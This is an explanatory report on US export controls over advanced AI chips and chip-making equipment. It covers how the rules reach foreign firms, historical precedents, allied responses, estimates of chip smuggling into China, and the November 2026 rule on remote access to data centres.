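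BIS turned to individual firms a week after announcing the country rule. On 23 November it moved to put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, which means they need a licence for every item under US export rules and will normally be refused one, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Malaysia soon pledged to tell data centre operators not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them services. Malaysia could promise this without finding out who imports AI chips, because BIS had supplied the names. BIS listed three of the companies as based in Malaysia, but Malaysia said that only two were Malaysian. The third may be PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company.

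## Applying one state's law to another state's firms

BIS did not need the consent of Singapore or Malaysia to act against Megaspeed. An Entity List entry binds the listed company's suppliers in every country, though it does not order the company itself to do anything. This is extraterritorial jurisdiction, a state's claim to regulate what people do outside its borders. It lets the state imposing the controls bypass a host government that cannot or will not direct its firms, but the host government may object, and may order its firms to do the opposite of what the controls require.

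### How a foreign sale comes under US law

US export rules apply to American goods wherever they are, so a product finished abroad may still be subject to them. Applied Materials wrongly assumed that assembling its chip-making tools in South Korea made them foreign products.

Goods made abroad usually come under the regulations if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of their value, or more than 10% if the buyer is in one of a few countries such as Iran. A Dutch machine that sells for $50 million and contains $5 million of controlled American parts could therefore normally go to China without a US licence. But BIS can lower the limit for particular products, and has set it at zero for some lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. A single controlled American part brings those machines under the regulations.

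Under the foreign direct product rule, a product need not contain anything American. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) sets out three ways in which a chip-making machine can qualify:

- its maker used specified American technology or software to produce it;
- it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself a product of such technology;
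- it contains a component, such as a chip, from a plant of that kind.

The rule applies only to combinations of goods, destinations, users and uses that BIS has chosen. Within those combinations it covers many goods, because BIS presumes that every chip was made with at least one American tool. A company selling a machine containing a chip to certain Chinese chip makers must treat the chip as a warning sign that the sale may need a US licence.

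Ownership can also connect a foreign sale to US law. The United States has at times claimed authority over foreign sellers because American companies own them. More recently it has looked at who owns the buyer, so a restriction on one Chinese company also covers its subsidiaries.

US export rules matter abroad mainly because the United States can punish foreign firms that break them. The Bureau of Industry and Security cannot close a factory in Germany, but it can cut off the factory's American supplies. Suppliers can still apply for licences to sell to a company on the Entity List. A denial order is harsher, because it bars a company from dealing in any item covered by the US regulations and bars others from supplying it with those items.

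### A chip made in Taiwan

Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs an AI chip with a TPP of 8,000, well above the 4,800 at which the main US control begins, and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, TSMC needs a licence from BIS because the chip is of a controlled type, is going to China, and is made with machines that are products of American technology, from companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. TSMC needs the licence even though no American company takes part in the sale, the chip goes straight from Taiwan to Shenzhen and so is not an American export, and it contains no American parts that would count towards the 25% limit.

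TSMC has good reason to comply with American rules whatever Taiwan's government does, because it depends on American equipment and spare parts and gets most of its revenue from customers in North America.

The rule can also cover much more ordinary products. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and car software that two of its German subsidiaries had made for Huawei. According to Miller & Chevalier, the subsidiaries' plants used chip-making equipment and microcontrollers that were direct products of American technology, and Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the users. BIS said that Bosch's small US export controls team lacked the expertise to deal with the rule when it appeared in 2020. The case shows that BIS can penalise a German company for German products. However, because Bosch reported the violations itself, the case does not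 show how many similar sales go undetected.

### The Soviet gas pipeline

The United States had tried to control European companies in this way long before it restricted chips. In the early 1980s several of them had contracts to supply turbines, compressors and pipe for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European companies could still deliver, so in June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. The extended ban covered contracts they had already signed. John Brown in Scotland, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy built turbines to General Electric's designs.

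European governments regarded the ban as unlawful. Britain ordered John Brown and three other companies not to comply, using a 1980 law passed to resist American claims of this kind. France ordered Dresser France, owned by a Dallas company, to deliver its compressors. When the first three left Le Havre in August, the US Commerce Department cut Dresser France off from American goods and technology, then took similar action against other suppliers. It soon limited these penalties to oil and gas equipment and technology.

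Sensor Nederland, whose ultimate owner was in Houston, refused to deliver 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, because they were going to the Soviet Union. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver them. It ruled that Sensor was a Dutch company and that international law gave the United States no basis for regulating the sale.

Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982, after less than five months, and Soviet gas reached France through the pipeline in early 1984. The European orders probably decided what the companies did, because their own governments could punish them at once and the American penalties were narrow. The Soviet Union also had alternatives, since the French company Alsthom could make the turbines' most important part itself and Soviet factories built their own turbines. Europeans resented being asked to give up sales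 while American farmers kept selling grain to the Soviet Union. Dutch critics now make a similar complaint about Nvidia's chip sales to China.

### Blocking laws and contrary orders

A blocking law, such as Britain's from 1980, forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws. According to *Готовим меры против США* (2026), a Russian technology news report by CNews, the European Union adopted its Blocking Statute in November 1996 in response to American laws on Cuba, Libya and Iran, and last activated it in 2018, over Iran.

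The statute worked badly in 2018, when Total, Maersk and other large European companies wound down their business in Iran anyway because access to the American market and to dollars was worth far more to them. A company can also hide its reasons. The EU's highest court held in 2021 that a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom did not have to give a reason for ending its contracts with an Iranian bank. But the subsidiary would have to prove that it was not obeying American sanctions if the evidence suggested that it was. The court also told German judges to consider what the company stood to lose by disobeying the United States.

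China has copied the idea and added stronger penalties. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) describes Decree 835, which took effect on 13 April 2026. CMS's *State Council Decree 835 countering unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction measures in practice* explains that China's Ministry of Justice leads decisions on whether a foreign measure is improper. Once officials have identified such a measure, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. If a foreign company does, the government can put it on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze its assets in China, fine it or stop its trade with China. Chinese companies that lose money because of the violation can sue for compensation.

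Officials have wide discretion because they may consider any factor they think relevant. Under a second decree from the same month, a company could face an investigation for ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions, according to Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026).

China has begun to use these powers, though mostly in other fields. On 2 May 2026 its commerce ministry used older rules from 2021 to forbid compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners. In May and August the government invoked Decree 835 to forbid cooperation with EU investigations of Chinese companies, according to Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026), which reproduces a summary of a US government warning to American businesses.

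If a Dutch company stops servicing machines in a Chinese chip factory because of an American rule, the factory could sue it and Beijing could freeze its Chinese assets. If it continues, BIS could cut off its supply of American parts. It may be able to ask one government for permission to obey the other, which both the EU statute and China's 2021 rules allow. Otherwise, it will probably obey whichever government can hurt it more. A blocking law therefore protects a company only if the penalty for breaking it is large enough to compete with the American one, but a penalty that large also threatens the company.

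### American monitors at ZTE

The threat of losing American supplies can push a foreign firm to accept American penalties, as it did with ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. ZTE had shipped American parts to Iran in its own equipment and hidden this from investigators. In March 2017 it agreed to plead guilty in a Texas court and to pay up to $1.19 billion. About $890 million was due immediately, and BIS suspended the other $300 million on condition that ZTE kept to the terms. BIS also suspended a seven-year denial order, which would have cut ZTE off from American supplies. The plea deal required an independent monitor at the company for three years.

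ZTE had told BIS that it was disciplining the employees responsible, but it had paid most of them full bonuses. On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the denial order, and ZTE could no longer buy Qualcomm chips or most of the other American parts its products needed. On 9 May it announced that its main operations had stopped.

President Trump then said he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business. Under a new settlement in June, ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the terms. It had to replace its whole board and senior leadership within 30 days. For ten years it also had to pay for a compliance team that BIS selected and that would report to both BIS and the company. BIS lifted the denial order on 13 July but kept a new suspended order that it could activate during the same ten years.

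ZTE replaced its board and survived. The Texas court's supervision ended in March 2022, while the BIS team's term runs until 2028. A US agency had changed the leadership of a Chinese company and placed its own monitors inside it, which no penalty on China as a country had achieved. Monitors make violations harder to hide, but they do not prove that a company has stopped breaking the rules. The denial order was so damaging that the two presidents became involved, and Washington withdrew it after three months.

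Huawei was harder to stop. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2019 and in 2020 used the foreign direct product rule to cut it off from TSMC. Its phone business shrank sharply, but Huawei had large stocks of chips, its own designers and strong government support. It now sells its own Ascend AI chips, which Chinese factories make partly with Dutch machines.

### How the Netherlands and Japan wrote their own rules

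Those machines come from ASML, the world's largest maker of lithography equipment. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and its older ones use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). In 2019 the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China at the last minute under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chip makers then bought DUV machines.

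After the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, it asked the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment, which affected Nikon and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker. The Netherlands began requiring them in September for ASML's better DUV machines, the NXT:2000i and later models.

In October 2023 the United States went beyond what the Dutch government had agreed to and restricted two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. According to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report drawing on Reuters, members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to obtain licences in both countries. In September 2024 the Dutch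 government introduced its own licence requirement for the two models, adopting the relevant American wording. ASML could now apply to its own government for licences, though it expected little change to its business, according to Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US*.

By July 2024, Washington was preparing a much broader rule on chip-making equipment. The draft would have exempted more than 30 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US government rules to allow export of some equipment to China*. The final rule, issued in December 2024, extended the foreign direct product rule to many foreign-made machines bound for China or for certain Chinese chip makers. It exempted most sales from listed countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea.

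The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose the listed countries because their governments belonged to international export control groups and had the legal authority to control the most important machines. A company in a country not on the list could still sell certain machines without a US licence if its government adopted equivalent controls. Companies with a parent in China could not use this exemption, wherever they were based. The exemption gave other governments a reason to acquire legal powers they lacked, and gave their toolmakers a reason to ask for them.

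The order of events suggests that American pressure helped produce the Dutch and Japanese laws, but that the December 2024 exemption did not, because most of those laws already existed. The best evidence of American influence is the Dutch decision of September 2024, when the government adopted American wording for two models that Washington already controlled. But the Dutch may have wanted some of the controls anyway. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had acted for Dutch security, and the new prime minister, Dick Schoof, a former intelligence chief, had long been suspicious of China.

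### The threat to end the exemptions

The Dutch and Japanese laws still leave a large gap by letting ASML and Tokyo Electron service advanced tools in Chinese factories that American toolmakers may not enter, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out. Without maintenance, software updates and spare parts, these tools gradually stop producing usable chips.

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close this gap. The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt controls equivalent to American ones, and the Senate version allows up to 90 more (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If talks with the allies failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply US law to the foreign machines. In the spring, Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*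 described the bill as prohibiting sales of advanced DUV machines to anyone in China and restricting equipment and servicing for every factory belonging to Huawei and four Chinese chip makers, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong.

In early December 2026, the last committee chairman whose approval the MATCH Act needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Its supporters have softened it a little, so toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of facing a complete ban. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep their exemptions until the act passes and the negotiating period ends.

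The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the US bill "extremely unwise". The Chinese state media outlet Global Times reported in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense* that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Netherlands will ask Washington not to apply the law even if it passes. A trade expert cited by CNews thinks the EU could also respond with its Blocking Statute.

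If the EU forbade ASML to obey the MATCH Act, ASML would be in a worse position than John Brown was in 1982. ASML makes light sources for its machines at a subsidiary in San Diego, which American officials can order to stop shipping. The EU ban would also add a European penalty to the American and Chinese ones. The EU might do better to threaten something Washington wants, which would put pressure on the United States instead of ASML.

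### Restricting the companies that listed companies own

The Entity List names companies one at a time, and a restricted company can set up a subsidiary under another name. BIS tried to solve this on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed ones. The rule covered Nexperia because its parent, Wingtech, was already on the list.

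The 50% rule adds together the stakes of all listed owners, so a company is covered if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. The rule does not automatically apply if one listed company owns 49% and appoints the whole board. When the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake. An exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a buyer, but not how much, must find out the share or apply for a licence.

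BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, six weeks after issuing it, in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earths, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Manufacturers need these metals for magnets and many other parts, and this time the United States and its allies were the ones depending on a supply they could not quickly replace. Some of the Chinese restrictions used the American method of claiming authority over goods made abroad. In October 2025 Beijing had extended its controls to certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value.

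The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the trade truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has not changed the rule, so it will take effect again when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimates that the suspension would reduce licence applications by only 245 in its first year, less than 1% of the number BIS handles in a year. This seems low for a rule that covers so many subsidiaries. Perhaps most sellers would drop a doubtful customer rather than apply for a licence. If so, the rule could stop many sales without giving BIS much work, but it could also stop sales that BIS would have allowed.

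### Whether anyone can replace the technology

All of these methods depend mainly on foreign companies needing American technology. ZTE could not replace its American chips in 2018, but the Soviet Union could get turbines elsewhere in 1982. In the case of chip-making tools, ASML could try to remove American parts from its machines, and China could try to build its own machines.

ASML would find removing American parts from its machines slow and expensive. A Japanese company, Gigaphoton, makes lasers for DUV machines, but ASML's own American subsidiary supplies the light sources for EUV machines. ASML also has less to gain from the change than it once had, because it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29% in 2025. Its American customers are also unlikely to welcome a product designed to escape US law.

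China has no domestic machine that can replace ASML's advanced DUV scanners in volume production, according to Tom's Hardware. But its chip makers have prepared for restrictions by buying more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and they probably have more than 300 in use. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion, but the quality of their production would decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. If these estimates are right, a ban on new sales would take years to affect those two companies much, and restricting maintenance would affect them sooner.

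ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would push China to develop competing technology faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, since Dassen estimates that a full ban on servicing could cut its revenue by 14% to 15%. That would be more than €4.5 billion on its 2025 revenue, several times the $1 billion to $1.5 billion usually cited for its service business in China, so he was probably also counting lost machine sales. China has been trying to replace foreign tools for years, and its leaders already have strong reasons to continue. Further restrictions may still speed up that effort by leading Chinese factories to accept worse domestic machines, which would give Chinese toolmakers customers and experience.

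A foreign company must also believe that the United States will keep a restriction in place. Washington withdrew the ZTE denial order after three months and the Affiliates Rule after six weeks, both during wider negotiations with China. A company that expects another reversal has less reason to give up Chinese customers, and a host government has less reason to pass an unpopular law. The MATCH Act would make American policy more predictable, because a future president could not drop the controls alone. It would also leave officials less room to reward allies for cooperating by exempting them, as they did with the Netherlands and Japan.

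## How controlled computing power reaches barred users

Chinese companies that have no substitute for American AI chips can still use them. Suppose 1,000 H100s are training a model for a company in Shanghai. A smuggler may have sent them from Malaysia to China without a licence. The chips may instead be in a Malaysian data centre that rents them to the company over a network. Or the seller may have shipped them to Shanghai under a licence. Public debate often calls all three cases evasion, although only the smuggler has clearly broken the law.

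A reseller that ships the chips to China without a licence breaks US export rules, and so does anyone who knowingly helps. Dealers in China risk little, because selling export-controlled chips is legal there, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out. Until November 2026, companies generally treated rental as lawful if the data centre had bought its chips lawfully, but BIS now argues that some of these arrangements have needed a licence since 2023. A licensed sale breaks no rules unless the seller lied in its application or the buyer ignores the licence's conditions.

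### Estimates of smuggled chips

Dealers in China can sell openly, so researchers can look for their advertisements. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found 132 offers of export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, according to its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for offers of servers and 400 for separate cards. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers thought the data patchy and probably unreliable. Six news outlets had also reported large deals, including one order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. Sellers told reporters that they used shell companies abroad and relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

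CNAS then simulated two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company, buy large quantities from server builders or chip makers, and send on only some of the chips. CNAS gave each unknown, such as the number of false cloud companies or the size of an order, a range of values, then drew from these ranges repeatedly to estimate the total. The median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, and the results ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year.

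Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000, or about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. This median isn't directly comparable with the CNAS one, because CNAS counted chips in a single year, while Epoch AI added up computing power over two years, and one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as more than two H100s. For 2024, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure. For 2025, it is 280,000 chips, but smugglers had moved on to newer models, so the median in computing power is 480,000 H100 equivalents.

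### Why the ranges are so wide

Epoch AI estimated the same total from two directions. It first listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips and arrived at about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up about nine tenths of the list, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Some of the chips may also never have reached China. The larger problem is how much smuggling never comes to light:

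total smuggled = known chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If 160,000 of the listed H100 equivalents reached China and investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total smuggled is 640,000. The total is 1.6 million if they detect 10% and 200,000 if they detect 80%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25% partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, so the estimate depends in large part on an analogy. Its report gives the range as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note.

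In its second calculation, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The lowest figures give a total of fewer than 8,000 chips, and the highest give 1.8 million. Epoch AI then raised the result somewhat to allow for companies that arrange their own smuggling.

The estimate based on allegations had a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents, and the one based on dealers had a median of 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results, which produced a narrower range than either alone. Averaging cancels errors only if the two methods make different ones, but both rely partly on the same newspaper investigations, so the range should probably be wider. Epoch AI also says the total almost certainly exceeds 300,000, which is slightly too confident given that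 its range starts at 290,000.

Other estimates look similar but are not independent of the CNAS estimate. An analyst at ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI took its method for counting dealers from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three figures are wrong in the same direction.

Customs data are a better check because they do not depend on journalists finding smugglers. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as one recording where goods were made and the other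 where they were last shipped from. On the other hand, the gap excludes servers that were declared as other goods, such as tea, when they entered China.

Much smaller numbers are easier to document. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit trade, used Chinese government records to show that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. These purchases leave little doubt that barred users can get the chips, but they are almost no help in estimating how many are smuggled in total. From all this evidence, it is reasonable to conclude that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled. But the evidence is too weak to distinguish 400,000 from a million, so it could not show whether a new enforcement measure had cut smuggling by a third.

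### Megaspeed

These estimates depend heavily on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that BIS moved to blacklist in November 2026. According to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so account for 111,000 of the H100 equivalents on Epoch's list.

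The Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation in a joint statement, which MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, summarised. With the listing that followed, the sequence is:

- 2024: the Commerce Department opened an investigation into suspected diversion.
- May 2025: it sought Nvidia's sales records.
- June 2025: American agents carried out a site check with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed a Megaspeed executive. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list the same month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.
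- 15 November 2026: Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the Commerce Secretary that his department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings.
- 17 November 2026: the two departments published their statement.
- 23 November 2026: BIS moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

None of these steps is a finding that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The statement described an investigation, and BIS can add a company to the Entity List without a trial if it has reasonable cause to believe the company poses a risk. The gap of 50,000 chips is suspicious, but some of those chips could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had not catalogued. Epoch AI allows for this by letting the number of chips Megaspeed diverted be as low as zero in its model.

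Cantwell's complaint about the delay has some merit. Nvidia's no-sell list binds only Nvidia, and 17 months passed before BIS acted to restrict every other supplier of American technology. Investigators sometimes have reason to wait, because a public listing can prompt a suspect to destroy evidence. Her letter also cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. That complaint concerns rented chips, and finding every missing chip would not have stopped the rental.

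### Chinese subsidiaries and the unenforced rule

A Chinese company can also try to buy chips for its own data centre abroad. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule merged this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement in another section of the regulations. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and exporters could not be sure whether the older requirement still applied.

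The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said the requirement had applied all along, because the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had covered only sales to companies without a parent in China or another embargoed country. A bureau spokesperson told reporters that the guidance merely clarified requirements "in place since 2023", according to Quartz (2026). BIS did not make genuine data centre operators switch off the chips they already had, and it let them keep servicing the machines until further notice.

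By then the subsidiaries had probably bought many chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips at scale, according to Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. An industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in this way, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. If 200,000 of them were B200s, a Blackwell chip, they would have had as much computing power as about 450,000 H100s. The misunderstanding about where a paragraph belonged could then have let these companies obtain about two thirds as much computing power as was smuggled in Epoch's median estimate. But the figure of hundreds of thousands of chips comes from one unnamed person, and there is no public count to check it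 against.

On BIS's reading, anyone who sold chips to those subsidiaries without a licence broke the rules. A seller facing a fine would probably reply that BIS had publicly stopped enforcing the only section where the requirement could still be found. BIS probably did mean to keep the requirement in May 2025, since it had no obvious reason to abandon a control on Chinese companies while it kept the others, but a reader probably could not have known that.

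### What the 2023 rule had already forbidden

The disagreement over rental is about the meaning of "for an entity". The October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Most exporters took this to mean chips that such a company would receive. In November 2026 BIS stated that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to that situation, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS says the words also cover chips that a Chinese company buys through someone else, and chips in a data centre where a Chinese company is the only remote user or takes more than 50% of the computing power.

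The history mostly counts against BIS. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In the 2023 document that introduced the words "for an entity", BIS wrote that it was concerned about Chinese companies renting capacity and "continues to evaluate how it may approach this", as quoted in Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*. BIS would probably not have written this if it had just banned the practice. It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that BIS thought a new law was necessary.

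BIS can answer that its old advice was about renting out chips, whereas the 2023 rule was about shipping them. If a seller delivers 5,000 chips to a Malaysian building knowing that one Chinese company has leased all of them for five years, the chips can reasonably be described as "for" that company. That reading works well for an exclusive tenant, but it is much harder to see how anyone could have found a 50% threshold in those three words. A seller in 2024 would have had to guess both the threshold and the tenants' future shares.

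The answer matters because BIS has told companies to report themselves if they broke the 2023 rule as BIS now interprets it. The National Law Review (2026) objects that this makes the prohibition retroactive. Nvidia seems to have taken the threshold seriously. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*, it told data centre operators earlier in November that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. No court has yet decided whose interpretation is right, and none may need to unless BIS tries to fine someone over an old rental deal.

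### The remote-access control

The rule of 19 November 2026 deals with rental explicitly, alongside the new licences for Malaysia and four other countries. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. With an H100 at 15,832 TPP, the limit works out as

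12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

so 758 H100s are just enough to exceed it. The same limit allows only 333 B200s. A data centre could give Chinese customers four of Nvidia's racks of 72 linked B200s, but not five. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much in a year without a licence.

The limit applies only to the chips that Chinese customers use, but exceeding it triggers a licence requirement for all advanced AI chips going to that data centre. Suppose an operator has 20,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, which puts it over the limit. Its suppliers then need a licence for its next delivery, even if a Norwegian bank will use every new chip. BIS judges the applications case by case. Many operators may decide to give up 4% of their business to avoid the licence requirement.

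Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips between buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which share resources and balance workloads "as a unified whole", according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026). The link can be purely digital. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Those 7,000 chips would be poor at training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but they would work well for running an existing model to answer users' questions.

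The control also covers customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one, according to A&O Shearman, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by working through a foreign partner. It does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. This rule would therefore not stop a Chinese company that loses its capacity in Johor from renting the same chips in Texas, although American officials would find it easier to monitor them there.

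#### When the use changes later

Chips can also come under the control long after delivery. If a data centre bought H100s in 2025 for local customers and rents 800 of them to a Chinese company in 2027, BIS will treat the change of use as an in-country transfer, which needs authorisation even though the chips have not moved. Whoever holds the chips must obtain it, including an operator that had no part in importing them. According to The National Law Review, sellers must warn their customers about this requirement when they deliver chips without a licence.

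This is the part of the rule most open to a legal challenge. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, and WilmerHale doubts that renting out a chip's capacity is clearly any of these. BIS can respond that its regulations already define an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. That definition fits a server sold to a new owner better than one that stays in place while its remote customers change. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to settle the matter, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes, but the bill has not become law.

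Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they wish to continue. The deadline applies to those that provide a "significant" volume of computing power, a term BIS has not defined. A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that anything above 12 million TPP counts. Operators that miss the deadline face restrictions on future exports. Losing access to new chips is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand, but one whose data centre is full and who is satisfied with its current chips loses much less by keeping Chinese tenants without a licence, at least until it needs replacements.

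#### The exclusion for recommender systems

A data centre may provide any amount of computing power to Chinese companies if they use it only for commercial recommender systems and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Recommender systems select which video, product or advertisement a user sees next. BIS requires that the systems be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting things, and excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

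The exclusion spares an ordinary business that poses little military risk, and it would suit a company such as ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. But it is the easiest part of the rule to abuse, because chips that rank videos can also train a language model. The supplier would see the same purchase order for either use, and even the operator may not know what its tenant is running.

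### Licensed sales to China

The United States has also let Chinese companies buy some AI chips openly. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the export limits of the time, so its sale to China was legal. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the restrictions of April 2025. By Epoch AI's count, these provided as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s.

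The stronger H200 needs a licence. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could receive it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to case-by-case review the following month, according to its *News and Updates*. The ceiling of 21,000 TPP seems to have been set with particular products in mind. AMD's MI325X falls just below it at 20,919, while Nvidia's B200 far exceeds it at about 36,000.

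The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year, but that forecast doesn't show how many applications the bureau would approve or how many chips each would cover. The cap on shipments to China, set at half of what a seller ships for American use, is a better guide to the volume of legal sales. If each H200 counts as one H100, legal sales could match Epoch's median estimate of smuggling once American customers had received about 1.3 million H200s.

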